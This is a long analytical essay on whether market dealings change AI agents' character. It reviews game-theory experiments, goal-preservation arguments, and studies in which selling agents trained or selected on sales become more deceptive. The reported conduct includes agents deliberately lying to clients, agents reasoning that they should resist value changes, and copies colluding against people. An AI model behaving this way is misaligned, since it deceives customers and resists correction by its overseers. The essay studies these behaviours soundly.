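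Atari and colleagues did not measure market integration, however, and rich countries differ from poor ones in many other ways. People in rich countries are also more likely to be online, where developers collect much of their training text. Survey answers are also opinions, given with no money at stake. Text from market societies includes many game theory textbooks in which the correct move is to defect, so a model that keeps all the money may reflect its training text as closely as one that shares it.

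Testing a model before its later training helps separate what it learned from text from what it learned afterwards. *Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) did this with seven families of small open models. Each family had a base version trained only to continue text, a version trained further on examples of good answers, and a version trained further still on preferences or rewards. Copies of each version played one another for 200 rounds. In a public goods game where they could see the last forty rounds, depending on the payoffs, the base versions contributed in 57 to 60% of their decisions and the most fully trained versions in 31 to 42%. The base versions were also the most cooperative, on average, in five other games.

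Learning from text may leave a model fairly cooperative, and later training may make it less so. But the base versions contributed almost as often when contributing cost two or three times as much, which looks more like inattention than generosity. Later training clearly matters a great deal. Affonso's 25 models must have learned from much of the same writing, yet the company that trained a model predicted its cooperation better than its size or reasoning ability did.

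### Why an agent would keep its goals

According to a well-known argument, an agent will try to keep whatever values it starts with. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made this argument in *The basic AI drives* (2008), and the philosopher Nick Bostrom refined it in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012).

Suppose a hotel's purchasing agent has one final goal, to save the hotel money, and someone offers to make it care about its suppliers as well. The agent predicts that after the change it would sometimes pay a struggling laundry more than it had to. It can judge that future only by the goals it has now. If it expects to save the hotel £10,000 a year as it is and £9,000 after the change, it counts the change as a loss of £1,000 a year. It may also predict that it would later approve of the change, but it disregards that approval because it would come from goals the agent doesn't yet have.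 The agent therefore refuses the change and, if it can, stops others from making it.

Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, describes a robot whose only goal is to win games of chess. It would resist an offer to make it play checkers too, because it would then play less chess. Bostrom notes that "drive" suggests a psychological tug, which the argument doesn't need. People fill in their tax returns without any drive to do so, because many of their other aims would suffer if they didn't. An agent could protect its goals for the same reason, without being attached to them.

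Bostrom also restricts the argument to final goals, since an agent will readily change its subgoals as it learns. If the hotel's agent finds that laundries give better prices to customers who pay promptly, it will pay promptly for as long as the discount lasts. Trade has then changed what the agent believes about laundries without changing its final goals.

Few merchants, by contrast, work out in advance how twenty years of business will change their character. Bostrom observes that people often seem happy to let their final goals drift. The old argument that commerce shapes character relied on this. A calculating agent that foresaw such drift would count it as a drawback of trading, and might turn down a profitable market to avoid it.

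The argument assumes that the agent has definite goals, foresees the change and can prevent it. Today's language models meet these conditions poorly, if at all. Their developers can retrain or replace them at will. Affonso found that cooperation in Google's models rose from 8% to 57% over a few generations, while in OpenAI's smallest models it fell from 50% to 1.5%. A firm that upgrades its agent may get one with a different character. The argument gives a reason for a capable calculator to keep its values, but doesn't show that any existing agent's values are fixed.

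### When a change of goals pays

Omohundro and Bostrom both list exceptions, and the most interesting one for commerce arises when partners can see an agent's goals. Bostrom notes that an agent may lose good deals because nobody trusts it to keep its side. It could adopt a new final goal of honouring its commitments and let others verify the change. Suppose this goal would cost the hotel's agent £1,000 a year by making it keep promises it would rather break, but would also get it £1,500 a year in better terms from suppliers. Judged by its present goals, the agent would gain £500 a year from the change.

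In this case, calculation alone changes the agent's values, so commerce would have formed its character even though it has no habits, guilt or childhood. After the change, the agent would keep a promise to a supplier it will never deal with again, even if nobody could find out. The goal-preservation argument then supports keeping the new value, because the agent would judge any plan to drop that value by how many commitments the plan would break.

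A lot depends on whether suppliers can verify the agent's goals. If they can observe only its conduct, the agent can get the same £1,500 by behaving well while they watch, without changing its goals. Suppliers would have to tell a real aim from a good imitation, which nobody can yet do by inspecting a model's weights. The agent would also acquire only as much conscience as its partners would pay for. They would pay for it to keep its promises to them, but hardly for it to be kind to a third party harmed by the deal or a stranger who overpays by mistake.

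Payment can also make an agent's values worse. Omohundro imagines a system so poor that it takes a marketer's money and adopts promoting the marketer's products as one of its own goals. But he also suggests that a criminal system might agree to add respect for the law to its goals to avoid imprisonment. Bostrom notes that an agent might delete part of its goals if storing it takes more resources than its likely importance justifies. A scruple that applies to one sale in a million would be a likely candidate for deletion.

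Other agents might welcome a change. One could have the final goal of becoming more compassionate, and would then look for experiences that made it so, possibly including trade. Another could be unsure what its values are. Suppose the hotel's agent aims to do whatever the manager would want on reflection, but doesn't know whether that includes sparing the laundry. If it drives the laundry out of business and the manager is appalled, it learns that its aim had included sparing the laundry all along. It will treat other suppliers better from then on, including those it meets only once. To an outsider this would look just like character formation, although the agent's deepest aim has stayed the same.

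What an agent of this kind learns from trade depends on what it counts as evidence. The manager's reaction is some evidence of what the manager values, while a rise in profits mainly shows what pays. An agent that mistook what pays for what is valued could conclude that it had wanted to squeeze laundries from the beginning.

### What a record of past dealings can change

Even if nobody retrains an agent on its deals, it can keep a record of them, for instance in a memory file that software later loads into its context. This record can greatly change how the agent behaves.

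Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Curse*, had copies of seven open models play four games for up to 500 rounds. The copies were told that another round was 99% likely, so cooperation could benefit them. The researchers varied how many past rounds the models could see. In 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, seeing more past rounds made the models less cooperative, whereas Montesquieu would have expected long acquaintance to make them gentler. GPT-OSS-20B cooperated in 92% of rounds of the prisoner's dilemma when it could see the last two rounds, and in 21% when it could see the last eighty. In the other ten combinations, cooperation stayed at 95% or higher throughout.

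The content of the record mattered more than its length. In a game about trust, the researchers showed the models a record of 80 rounds but replaced 78 of them with invented rounds in which everyone had cooperated. Cooperation recovered substantially in all five models tested this way. Anyone with access to an agent's files can replace the history that made it uncooperative, which no one can do for a merchant whom customers have cheated for years.

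Explicit reasoning often made the decline worse, because the models used it to go over old defections. In the most extreme case, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated every time when it answered immediately, but only 7% of the time when it reasoned first. Besides being poor conduct, this was a miscalculation, because players who stop cooperating when they can see eighty rounds of history may face losses for hundreds more rounds.

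Changing the weights had a much more general effect. The researchers fine-tuned one model, Mistral-7B, on examples of forward-looking reasoning about the public goods game. With eighty rounds ahead, its cooperation in that game rose from 50% to almost 100%. In the trust game, which was not part of the training, it rose from 35% to 100%.

### Does good conduct outlast the dealings?

The old question is whether an agent that has dealt with others many times still behaves well when it has nothing more to gain from them. *Coopshift* comes closest to testing this. Liu and colleagues showed each model a scripted record of earlier rounds and asked for its next move. In one version, they told it this was the last round. In the other, they told it that another round was 99% likely, that its move would be visible in future rounds, and that it should maximize its points in the long run.

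A player who wanted only points would contribute nothing to a public pool in the last round. The small models contributed 74% of the time when told the round was the last and 73% when the game was likely to go on. The announcement made a clear difference in a game about sharing a limited resource, where they held back 44% of the time in the last round and 59% otherwise. So these models mostly didn't exploit the last round, either because they valued cooperation or because, unlike GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, they didn't understand the announcement.

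Liu and colleagues also tested whether records of real games affected models' choices in a last round, by having each model choose both with and without the records. Seeing them lowered contributions by 16 percentage points in the models trained on examples and by 12 in those with further training, though the effect varied widely between model families. Nothing in the records could change what a last-round contribution would earn, but the models responded to them anyway, as people do when they carry habits from repeated games into one-off ones. Unlike with people, the researchers could remove the effect by removing the text.

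A last round still doesn't test how an agent treats a departing stranger, because the model faces the partners in its record and may contribute to return a favour or refuse in revenge. No experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have let agents with memory trade repeatedly and then paired them with an anonymous stranger they would never meet again.

This experiment would not be hard to run. Researchers could have a model with fixed weights make a thousand sales in a market where customers return. They could then have it meet a stranger who overpays, once with its records and once without, and have a copy that has never traded meet the same stranger. Without its records, the experienced agent would have the same weights and context as the new copy, so the two could differ only by chance. Any increase in fairness from the thousand sales would therefore have to come from the agent's records.

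Whether that would count as a change of values depends partly on what the agent is. If the agent is the model alone, its values have stayed the same and it has only read something new. But a firm deploys the model together with its memory, and if that memory always includes a note that the agent deals fairly with everyone, the note may guide its conduct as reliably as a conviction would. The note would also be much easier to lose than a conviction. The firm could delete it to save space, a rival could tamper with it, and an agent able to edit its own memory might remove it the first time it conflicted with a more important goal.

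## What happens when market success trains or selects AI agents?

An agent with fixed weights can make many sales without learning from them, but the firm that runs it can use the results to change its agents. Suppose an online shop runs fifty copies of a sales agent, and some sell more than others. The shop could fine-tune the model on the pitches that led to sales, let each agent read its own results and rewrite its instructions, or replace the ten worst sellers with copies of the best. With each method, commerce changes something that lasts beyond the sale, and both Montesquieu's hope and Hirsch's fear depend on such lasting changes.

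The shop can change its agents' honesty without intending to. It keeps whatever sold, so if the winning pitches were franker or more misleading than the rest, its agents will gradually become so too. Researchers have tried all three methods in simulated markets.

### Training on what sells

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, fine-tuned two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, on the choices of simulated customers, voters and social media users. In the sales task, a model read the description of an electronic product from Amazon and wrote two pitches for it. Twenty customers, each played by GPT-4o-mini with a different biography, commented on both pitches and picked one. El and Zou then trained the model on the pitch most customers picked. In a second version, they also trained it to predict the customers' comments. They did the same with campaign messages for political candidates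 and with posts about news stories. The models had instructions to stay truthful throughout.

After training, the models wrote messages about 1,024 new products, and as many new candidates and news stories. GPT-4o checked each message for problems by comparing it with the facts behind it. The table gives the share of messages with each problem before training and after the second version of training.

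| Problem | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresenting a product | 0.9% → 1.3% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Populist rhetoric in a campaign | 26.7% → 29.9% | 23.0% → 25.0% |
| Disinformation in a campaign | 5.7% → 7.2% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Encouraging unsafe behaviour in a post | 1.6% → 1.9% | 1.0% → 1.4% |
| Disinformation in a post | 1.7% → 4.8% | 7.8% → 5.5% |

Across both versions of the training, the problems became more common in 18 of 20 comparisons, and both exceptions were disinformation in Llama's posts. One pitch for a watch case didn't mention the case's material before training, but afterward it included praise for soft silicone, which wasn't in the product description. In a post about a bombing, a death toll of at least 78 became 80.

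El and Zou report most of these changes as relative increases, which makes them sound larger than they are. Llama's 14% rise in misrepresentation means about 27 bad pitches in 1,024 instead of 23. GPT-4o checked the untrained model's pitches three times and flagged 1.8% of them once and 2.5% the other two times, so the checker's inconsistency could account for the whole rise. Qwen's posts are much stronger evidence, since the number with disinformation rose from about 17 to 49. The paper's abstract also pairs a 4.9% gain in votes with 22.3% more disinformation, although the first result comes from Llama and the second from Qwen.

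El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described only by traits such as age, education and income. Misrepresentation and populism rose again, by nearly a fifth on average. Campaign disinformation stayed level on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. So the direction of the change depends partly on the audience. Some of the change may also come from the training itself. El and Zou compared the trained models only with untrained ones, and not with a copy trained on randomly chosen pitches, which would have shown how much of the change came from the customers' preferences.

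Simulated customers were a fair guide to people's first impressions. They preferred the trained Llama's pitches to the untrained model's about 56% of the time, and human participants did so in 520 of 925 comparisons, also 56%. But both groups judged the pitches without receiving the product. A real customer who finds that a case advertised as silicone is hard plastic can return it, complain and shop elsewhere next time. El and Zou suggest that real users might penalize fabricated claims.

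The old argument depends on that missing step. Smith's Dutch merchants had repeat customers to lose, and a cheated buyer at Rustagi's livestock markets could at least punish the seller's clan. El and Zou's customers couldn't inspect the goods and had neither remedy, so the argument gives no reason to expect their sellers to be honest.

### Agents that rewrite their own instructions

Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Deception*, let agents revise their own strategies without changing the models' weights. They wrote 50 scenarios in which two agents bid for a client's job. Each bidder had a private profile of its true skills, costs and schedule. The client, played by GPT-4o, saw only what the bidders said. A second GPT-4o acted as auditor, read the private profiles and counted false claims. After a session, the agent reviewed what had happened, drew a lesson and rewrote its instructions.

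Without instructions on whether they could deceive, the six models tested won 2% to 10% of their bids before the revision and 20% to 48% after it. They also made false claims more often. Ying and colleagues conclude that competition makes deception emerge spontaneously as an "evolutionarily stable strategy".

Their figures support a weaker claim. The agents made at least one false claim in 84 to 94% of sessions before they revised their instructions, so deception did not emerge from the revision. GPT-5's win rate rose from 6% to 48%, while its false claims rose only from 3.5 to 3.9 per session. Most of its gain must have come from something other than more lies, perhaps from better lies or better salesmanship. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if a population that uses it can resist a few newcomers who do something else. Testing that would take many generations, and these agents revised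 their instructions only once.

The agents did often lie on purpose, though. Without any guidance about honesty, Gemini explicitly chose deception in its reflections in 80% of turns and Qwen did so in 60%, so their false statements were not just mistakes.

Ying and colleagues also told some agents to look for honest strategies and others to look for misleading ones. Gemini won every bid when told to look for honest strategies, so honesty could succeed. But it's hard to say how honest those strategies were, because Gemini and Kimi made more than five false claims per session under that instruction, compared with fewer than four for agents without guidance. The researchers interpret this number as rhetorical effort, although they define it as a count of deceptive claims.

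Deceptive strategies also transferred better to new jobs. When the researchers took strategies from one scenario into nine others, Gemini and Qwen won every time with the misleading ones, while Qwen won 67% of the time with the honest one. An invented list of satisfied clients will impress almost anybody, whereas an honest bidder has to find something true about itself that the client wants. But each session ended when the client chose a winner, so agents never had to answer for promises they didn't keep, such as a missed deadline.

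### Markets that only decide whom to copy

In both of these experiments the agents learned from results. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) removed learning. In each of 25 rounds, twenty agents, all running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, answered the same arithmetic problem, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936). They differed only in their system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a model's context. Nobody told them that they were in a market, what it paid for or how they were doing, and they had no memory of earlier rounds.

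Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and received 100 for every answer, right or wrong. In one market, each wrong answer incurred a fine of 500. In the other, each token of output (a word or piece of a word) cost one unit. An agent went bankrupt when its balance fell below zero, and a new agent replaced it, using a rewritten copy of a prompt from one of the five most profitable agents. In a third, neutral condition, the researchers removed two agents at random each round and copied others at random. They ran each condition ten times.

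| | Errors fined | Output charged | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, first to last round | 37% → 94% | 37% → 10% | 38% → 67% |
| Tokens used per answer | 312 → 443 | 309 → 160 | 310 → 383 |

The two markets diverged because one charged agents for errors and the other charged them for output. In the first, an error cost 500 units, so an agent gained 100 when it was right and lost 400 when it was wrong, and had to be right 80% of the time to break even. In the second, an agent broke even at 100 tokens, whether or not its answer was right. A typical starting agent lost a little over 200 units a round in either market and could expect to go bankrupt in about five rounds. The survivors in the first market had prompts with lines such as "Double-check your calculations", while one prompt in the second included the line "Silence is mandatory".

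The second market selected for brevity and, although nobody wanted wrong answers, it also selected for error. Models multiply large numbers more reliably when they write out the steps, so agents that wrote less made more mistakes. Across all agents, the correlation between token count and accuracy was 0.82. Steuart's princes, by contrast, selected for skill with money and were lucky that mildness came with it.

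Some of the improvement in the first market may not have come from selection. In the neutral condition, where the researchers chose at random whom to copy, accuracy still rose from 38% to 67%. With ten runs this could be chance, but Claude may also tend to make a prompt more thorough whenever it rewrites one. That tendency could account for as much as half of the first market's rise from 37% to 94%. The collapse in the second market is much clearer evidence of selection, because selection there had to work against any such tendency.

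The experiment provides little direct evidence about honesty, since a wrong sum isn't a lie. Still, a customer who relied on one of the silent calculators would get a worthless answer nine times out of ten, even though the agent didn't intend to cheat him or know that it was saving money.

### Generosity over ten generations

An earlier paper, *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024), found that selection can go along with more cooperation. Its models are now well out of date, but its design is still instructive. Twelve agents started with 10 units each and met in random pairs for twelve rounds. One agent in each pair could give up any amount, and the other received twice that amount. The same two agents never met twice, so no one could return a favour directly. But the donor could see what share the recipient had given when it was last a donor, what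 share that gift's recipient had given the round before, and so on for up to three steps.

After the twelve rounds, the richest half of the agents survived. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and wrote their own, and the game began again. This went on for ten generations. The agents' weights stayed the same, but they passed on advice, a little like the trading peoples in Enke's study who told their children folk tales.

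Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more generous on average over the generations. One first-generation agent planned to open by giving 40%, while one tenth-generation agent planned to open by giving 62% and had detailed rules for treating stingy recipients. GPT-4o became less generous, with the opening gift falling from 20% to 6% in the examples that Vallinder and Hughes print. Gemini 1.5 Flash showed no reliable trend.

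Even Claude succeeded in only three of five runs. The first generation gave at least 50% on average in those three runs, and 44% and 47% in the two that failed. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that cooperation must start above some threshold to survive, which is plausible, though five runs are very few. They also tried letting donors pay to reduce a recipient's wealth. Claude hardly ever did this and ended up richer, while Gemini did it in 14% of encounters and ended up poorer.

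It isn't clear that selection caused Claude's improvement. In the best run, Claude's newcomers were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, while GPT-4o's newcomers were less generous than the survivors they had read. Claude might therefore have drifted towards generosity even if the survivors had been chosen at random. Vallinder and Hughes raised this possibility. Pilgrim and colleagues later pointed out that the experiment's design cannot rule it out, so they added a neutral condition to their own study.

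The agents also knew that their goal was to end up with as many units as possible and that the best half would survive. A generous agent may have worked out that donors would treat it better. Vallinder and Hughes cite a standard result about when this works. Suppose a donor gives up *c*, the recipient gains *b*, and the donor knows the recipient's record with probability *q*. Then a population that gives only to those with a good enough record can resist free riders if *qb* > *c*. In this game *b* is twice *c*, so donors need to know the record more than half the time. The record covers only what agents have done, so an agent that cares only about its own wealth can have an excellent one.

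### When a fair disposition pays

For selection to improve character, agents that really care about fairness must do better than agents that don't. Economists have studied when this happens, using an idea that Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari introduced in a 1992 paper on why people reciprocate. An agent acts on its preferences, and the more it earns, the more others copy it. An agent that wants something besides money may still earn more than the others, in which case its preferences will spread.

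In the same prisoner's dilemma as before, two cooperators get 3 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a defector who meets a cooperator gets 5 and leaves him with 0. Suppose half the traders in a market want only money. The other half are principled. They dislike cheating a fair partner so much that the extra profit doesn't tempt them, but they are willing to cheat a partner who cheats. Each trader meets one random partner, once.

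If traders can see each other's dispositions, two principled traders who meet cooperate and earn 3 each. A principled trader who meets a selfish one defects, so both earn 1. On average, the principled traders earn 2 and the selfish ones 1. If traders copy whoever earns more, the principled disposition becomes more common.

Now suppose that dispositions are hidden and the principled traders cooperate with everyone. They earn 3 half the time and nothing the other half, averaging 1.5. The selfish traders earn 5 half the time and 1 the other half, averaging 3, so selfishness spreads. As it does, principled traders who notice how often they get cheated will stop cooperating with strangers, and eventually everyone earns 1.

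In 2007, Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya showed more generally that when players can see each other's preferences, an outcome can last only if it is efficient, which in this example means mutual cooperation. When players can't see them, an outcome can last only if nobody could earn more by acting differently, which here means mutual defection.

When traders can't see each other's dispositions, principled traders still have one way to gain a foothold in a selfish market, which is to meet each other more often than they would by chance. Suppose a few enter the market and cooperate with everyone. If more than a third of their meetings are with each other, they earn more than 1 on average, which is what selfish traders earn from each other. Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull analysed this kind of sorting in 2013 and found that the preferences that last combine self-interest with a concern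 to do what would be best if everyone did it. The more often traders meet others like themselves, the stronger the moral concern is in that mix.

These economists were not writing about language models, but their theory raises two questions about them. The first is how much of an agent's disposition its partners can see. At present they see only its words and its record, so a market today is closer to the case in which dispositions are hidden. Similarly, the client dealing with Ying and colleagues' bidding agents could not tell an honest bidder from a liar.

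The second is how often copies meet. If thousands of firms use the same model, its copies will deal with one another constantly, and sorting of this kind could favour cooperative models more than it ever favoured cooperative people. But cooperation between copies could harm everyone else. Two sellers that trust each other can agree to keep prices high, and Vallinder and Hughes warn that people would not want AI agents to collude against them.

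### Breeding or natural selection?

Someone designed the market in each of these experiments. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety argues that selection will shape AI agents whether or not anyone designs it. He starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for evolution: individuals must vary, later ones must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread faster than others. He expects AI agents to meet all three because there will be many kinds of them, developers build new ones from old ones, and customers and rivals copy whatever works.

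Hendrycks expects market selection to produce selfish agents, meaning agents that behave in ways that spread their own kind at others' expense, whether or not they intend to. Suppose one company tells its agent never to break the law and another tells its agent only not to get caught. The second agent can do everything the first can, and can also commit profitable crimes. It will earn at least as much, so more companies will copy it. A developer who builds a kind agent doesn't stop this process, because others will build less scrupulous agents that outcompete it.

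Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows. Dogs meet the conditions too, yet breeders have made many of them meek and obedient by refusing to breed from those that bite. The result of selection depends on who or what does the selecting, and so far people decide which AI systems to develop, release and withdraw. Boudry and Friederich call this domestication and think it is a better model for AI than evolution in the wild.

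They add that competition between firms need not change this. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer because passengers avoid unsafe airlines and regulators punish them. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed serious security failures, and the legal settlements helped bankrupt the airline. The nuclear industry also became safer over the decades, although early critics had predicted that competition would lower its standards.

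The airline example works because nobody can overlook a crash, whereas a pitch that calls hard plastic silicone is easy to miss and may well sell more cases. A shop that selected its agents by sales could then be selecting for that pitch without meaning to. Boudry and Friederich allow for such accidents. They say that domesticated doesn't mean safe, and mention breeders who ended up with poisonous crops because they couldn't see which genes they were reviving. The market for short answers was domesticated in their sense, yet its agents became nearly useless.

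Developers can watch for bad traits and refuse to select agents that show them. OpenAI's fine-tuning service rejected a job from El and Zou because of its election content. They found no comparable limit on training models to make sales or attract attention.

*Evolvable AI* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, where people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, where selection arises in an open environment without such control. Boudry welcomes the distinction, which matches his own, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* (2026), and counts today's methods of selecting prompts and models as breeding. Müller and colleagues answer in their *Reply to Boudry* (2026) that scientific uncertainty is no reason to delay cost-effective precautions where the harm could be irreversible. Rana and Singh object in *Evolvable AI needs operational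 risk thresholds* (2026) that regulators can't use the distinction until someone turns it into measurable thresholds.

In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry argues that deception can benefit an organism because its genes spread if the trick works. A language model already in use has no such stake, he argues, because its future spread doesn't depend on whether anyone believes it. This is true of an agent whose sales results aren't used to train or select later agents. It stops being true once a firm trains the next version on the pitches that sold, or copies the agents that made the most money. A successful lie then shapes the next generation, even if the agent that told it has no interest in having successors.

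The two sides agree about the danger of agents that copy themselves without supervision. Boudry and Friederich say Hendrycks is right about this danger if AI systems "go feral" and compete for resources in that way. Boudry also supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. The shop with fifty sales agents falls between this case and careful breeding, because its managers control every copy but let sales figures determine which agents are copied.

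### Whose character changes?

Replacing the worst sellers with copies of the best is selection, as when the dishonest owner of the cloth stall went bankrupt. The arithmetic markets are the purest case because their agents had no way to learn. They show that commerce can change how a whole market behaves without shaping anyone's character.

Rewriting an individual agent's instructions changes how it behaves, but the instructions are part of its context, so the shop can undo the change by restoring the old text.

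Fine-tuning comes closest to what Ricard and Hirsch had in mind, because it changes the model's weights. El and Zou's models kept making false claims about products they had never seen, even with no customer there to reward them. That looks like a lasting disposition, although a model may have learned only what a winning pitch sounds like, without coming to care about winning or to care less about the truth. One way to find out is to test whether the change spreads to other kinds of conduct. El and Zou cite earlier research in which models trained on a narrow set of unsafe examples began to behave deceptively elsewhere, but they tested their own models only on the tasks used in training. Nobody has yet tested how one of these trained sellers treats a stranger who overpays by mistake.

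The hopeful version of the argument is just as untested. None of these four experiments trained an agent's weights in a market where customers find out what they have bought and then decide whether to return. The experiment that fined errors suggests that selection can favour reliable work when someone checks every answer, but its tasks were sums, which are unusually easy to check. It doesn't show whether selection would favour agents that are honest about unchecked work when customers check only one delivery in twenty.

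Simulated buyers may also become less of a limitation. El and Zou point out that people may soon leave much of their shopping to AI assistants, and a seller trained on simulated customers would then have trained on something very like the real ones. An AI assistant might compare every claim with the product's specifications before paying, or it might see only the pitches, as El and Zou's simulated customers did.

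## What keeps an agent honest if its values stay fixed?

El and Zou's trained sellers had no returning customers to lose. If they had, self-interest might have kept them honest for years, and simple arithmetic shows how large a temptation it can overcome.

### What the next deal is worth

Suppose an agent earns *v* from every honest deal. It can cheat once for an extra *g*, but after that nobody will deal with it again. The next deal is worth only a fraction *d* of the present one, because it comes later and may never come at all. The deal after that is worth *d*², and so on, so all the later deals together are worth

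*dv* + *d*²*v* + *d*³*v* + … = *dv*/(1 − *d*).

An agent that cheats gains *g* but loses the value of its future deals, which is *dv*/(1 − *d*). It therefore does at least as well by staying honest when *g* is no more than that value. If *d* is 0.9, for example, its future deals are worth nine times as much as one deal, so an agent that earns £10 a deal will turn down any cheat that brings in less than an extra £90.

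Smith's contrast between merchants and ambassadors fits this condition. Suppose both value a pound next year at 95p today, a yearly discount factor of 0.95. The table shows how large a gain each would resist.

| Time between deals | *d* | Largest extra gain the agent resists |
|---|---|---|
| Twenty deals a day | 0.999993 | 142,000*v* |
| One day | 0.99986 | 7,100*v* |
| One week | 0.9990 | 1,010*v* |
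| One year | 0.95 | 19*v* |
| Forty years | 0.13 | 0.15*v* |

A merchant who deals daily and earns £1 each time would refuse to cheat for £7,000, but a state that negotiates once every forty years and expects £1 million from an honest treaty would cheat for an extra £150,000.

The *v* in this condition should include only the amount a deal earns the agent beyond what it could earn elsewhere. A dealer who can sell the same cloth at the same price in the next town loses very little when his customers leave.

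The value of *d* depends on both how often an AI agent trades and what it is trying to achieve. An agent can close more deals in an hour than a merchant in a year, which ought to make it extremely reliable. But if a shop tells its agent to maximise this week's sales, the agent has no reason to protect next week's, and near the end of the week it may cheat customers the shop wanted to keep for years.

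### Four ways for honesty to stop paying

Customers don't notice every cheat. If they notice with probability *p*, the expected loss shrinks in proportion, and honesty pays only when *g* is at most *p* times *dv*/(1 − *d*). A merchant who deals daily and is caught once in every hundred cheats will resist gains only up to 71*v*. The probability is zero for the stranger who overpays by a shilling. A calculating agent can also choose whom to cheat, and might give short measure only to customers who never weigh their purchases.

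A known last deal has the same effect, because there is no later business to lose. If both sides know which deal is last, both expect cheating in it, however they behaved earlier. Behaving well in the second-to-last deal then does nothing to secure honest treatment in the last, and the same reasoning applies all the way back to the first. Agents can avoid this if they can bind themselves in advance, perhaps through code that others can read, or if they don't know when the dealings will end. A firm therefore has some reason not to tell its purchasing agent when it will be retired.

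An agent that cheats may also be able to come back under a new name. If customers treat the new name just like the old one, the agent loses only what the new name cost. Customers can protect themselves by distrusting newcomers, for example by giving every new name 30 trial deals that earn it nothing. A daily trader that cheats and starts again would then lose about 30*v*, compared with 7,100*v* if it could never return. But every honest newcomer also has to get through the 30 deals. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) describes this burden on newcomers as an inherent social cost of cheap pseudonyms.

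Finally, the agent's next partner may not know how it treated the last one. An agent that cheats then loses only one customer, who might not have come back anyway. Long-distance traders in medieval Europe had this problem, and economists have studied how they could have solved it.

### Judges without police

In the twelfth and thirteenth centuries, merchants at the Champagne fairs often brought only samples and promised to deliver the rest later. A seller could send poor cloth and never return, and the fair's judges could not seize his goods in another country. Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990), in *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade*, modelled how such judges could still keep merchants honest.

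They first considered traders who never meet the same partner twice. If everyone knows how everyone else has behaved, honesty can still be in a trader's interest, because the next partner will punish a trader who cheated the last one. If traders know nothing about their partners' pasts, they all cheat at every opportunity. Honest trade therefore requires that traders can learn about each other's past conduct, but not that any two of them deal with each other often.

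Telling every merchant about every deal would have been far too expensive. In the model, a judge instead records only the judgments that traders have failed to pay. Before a deal, each trader pays the judge a small fee to ask whether the other has any unpaid judgments. If neither does, they trade. A trader who is cheated can complain, at some cost, and the judge awards damages. Nobody can force the cheat to pay, but if he refuses, the judge records it and future partners will refuse to trade with him.

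This arrangement requires several people to do things that mainly benefit others. A merchant who checks his partner's record helps deter cheating in general, so he might prefer to save the fee and let others check. The judge therefore hears complaints only from merchants who checked beforehand, and partners feel free to cheat anyone who didn't. A victim might not bother to complain about money he has already lost, so the damages must be worth more than the trouble of claiming them. They must also be large enough to make cheating unprofitable, but not so large that the cheat would rather stop trading than pay.

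The condition for this to work looks almost the same as the one above. The honest profit *v* is now what remains after the judge's fee, and the future must be worth at least as much as the gain from cheating. It must also outweigh the cost of paying damages just large enough to make a complaint worthwhile. In one of Milgrom and colleagues' examples, cheating earns seven times the profit of an honest deal, the fee takes a third of the honest profit, and a complaint costs three times the honest profit. Honesty still pays if *d* is at least 0.9.

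The judge might also threaten to damage an honest merchant's reputation unless the merchant pays a bribe. Milgrom and colleagues show that the system can survive some threats of this kind, but they don't examine every form of extortion.

Historians have disputed whether private judges did this at the fairs. Edwards and Ogilvie (2012), in *What Lessons for Economic Development Can We Draw from the Champagne Fairs?*, found that public institutions enforced the contracts and that the fairs rose and declined with public authorities' policies. If they are right, Champagne is not an example of the model, though the model still shows how a list of unpaid judgments could support trade without a state.

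### What is a reputation worth if names are free?

A modern marketplace can easily keep such a list, and an AI agent can check a partner's record in a fraction of a second. Making sure that the record belongs to the agent now using it is much harder. Medieval traders could recognize a disgraced cloth dealer at the next fair by his face and accent, but an agent identified only by a cryptographic key can leave its record behind by creating a new key, which takes almost no effort or money.

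Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, point out that a good reputation can tempt an agent as well as restrain it. Customers trust a reputable agent with more money, so it has more to lose by stealing and also more to steal. Suppose an agent handles £1,000 of other people's money a day for a 2% fee. Stealing the money would gain it £980 more than that day's fee. If starting again under a new name costs £5,000, including the business it loses while it is unknown, theft doesn't pay. Once its reputation brings it £10,000 a day to handle, theft would gain it £9,800 more than the fee, so it does better to take the money and disappear unless the cost of starting again has grown as well.

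In practice, an agent with a longer record usually loses more by taking a new name, because it has more to rebuild. In Gatta and colleagues' model, reputation has a score and a depth, which is the amount of evidence behind the score. An agent loses both if it takes a new name, but if it cheats and keeps its old name, it may lose only some of its score, and its long record continues to attract customers. Gatta and colleagues therefore stress that a market needs ways to connect misconduct with the name responsible.

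They also consider a stake, a deposit that the agent forfeits if it cheats. In the example above, a deposit of £6,000 would make the larger theft unprofitable. But money held as a deposit can't earn anything elsewhere, so honest agents pay for this protection too, and they may put less effort into their work as a result.

An agent can also fake a good reputation by using many identities, which is called a Sybil attack. In an example from *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), an agent registers a crowd of identities that vouch for it and drown out a real customer's warning. The proposed remedy is to tie each identity to a verified person or organisation, so that others can see when supposed customers all belong to the seller. The person or organisation behind the agent then has something to lose, even if the agent doesn't.

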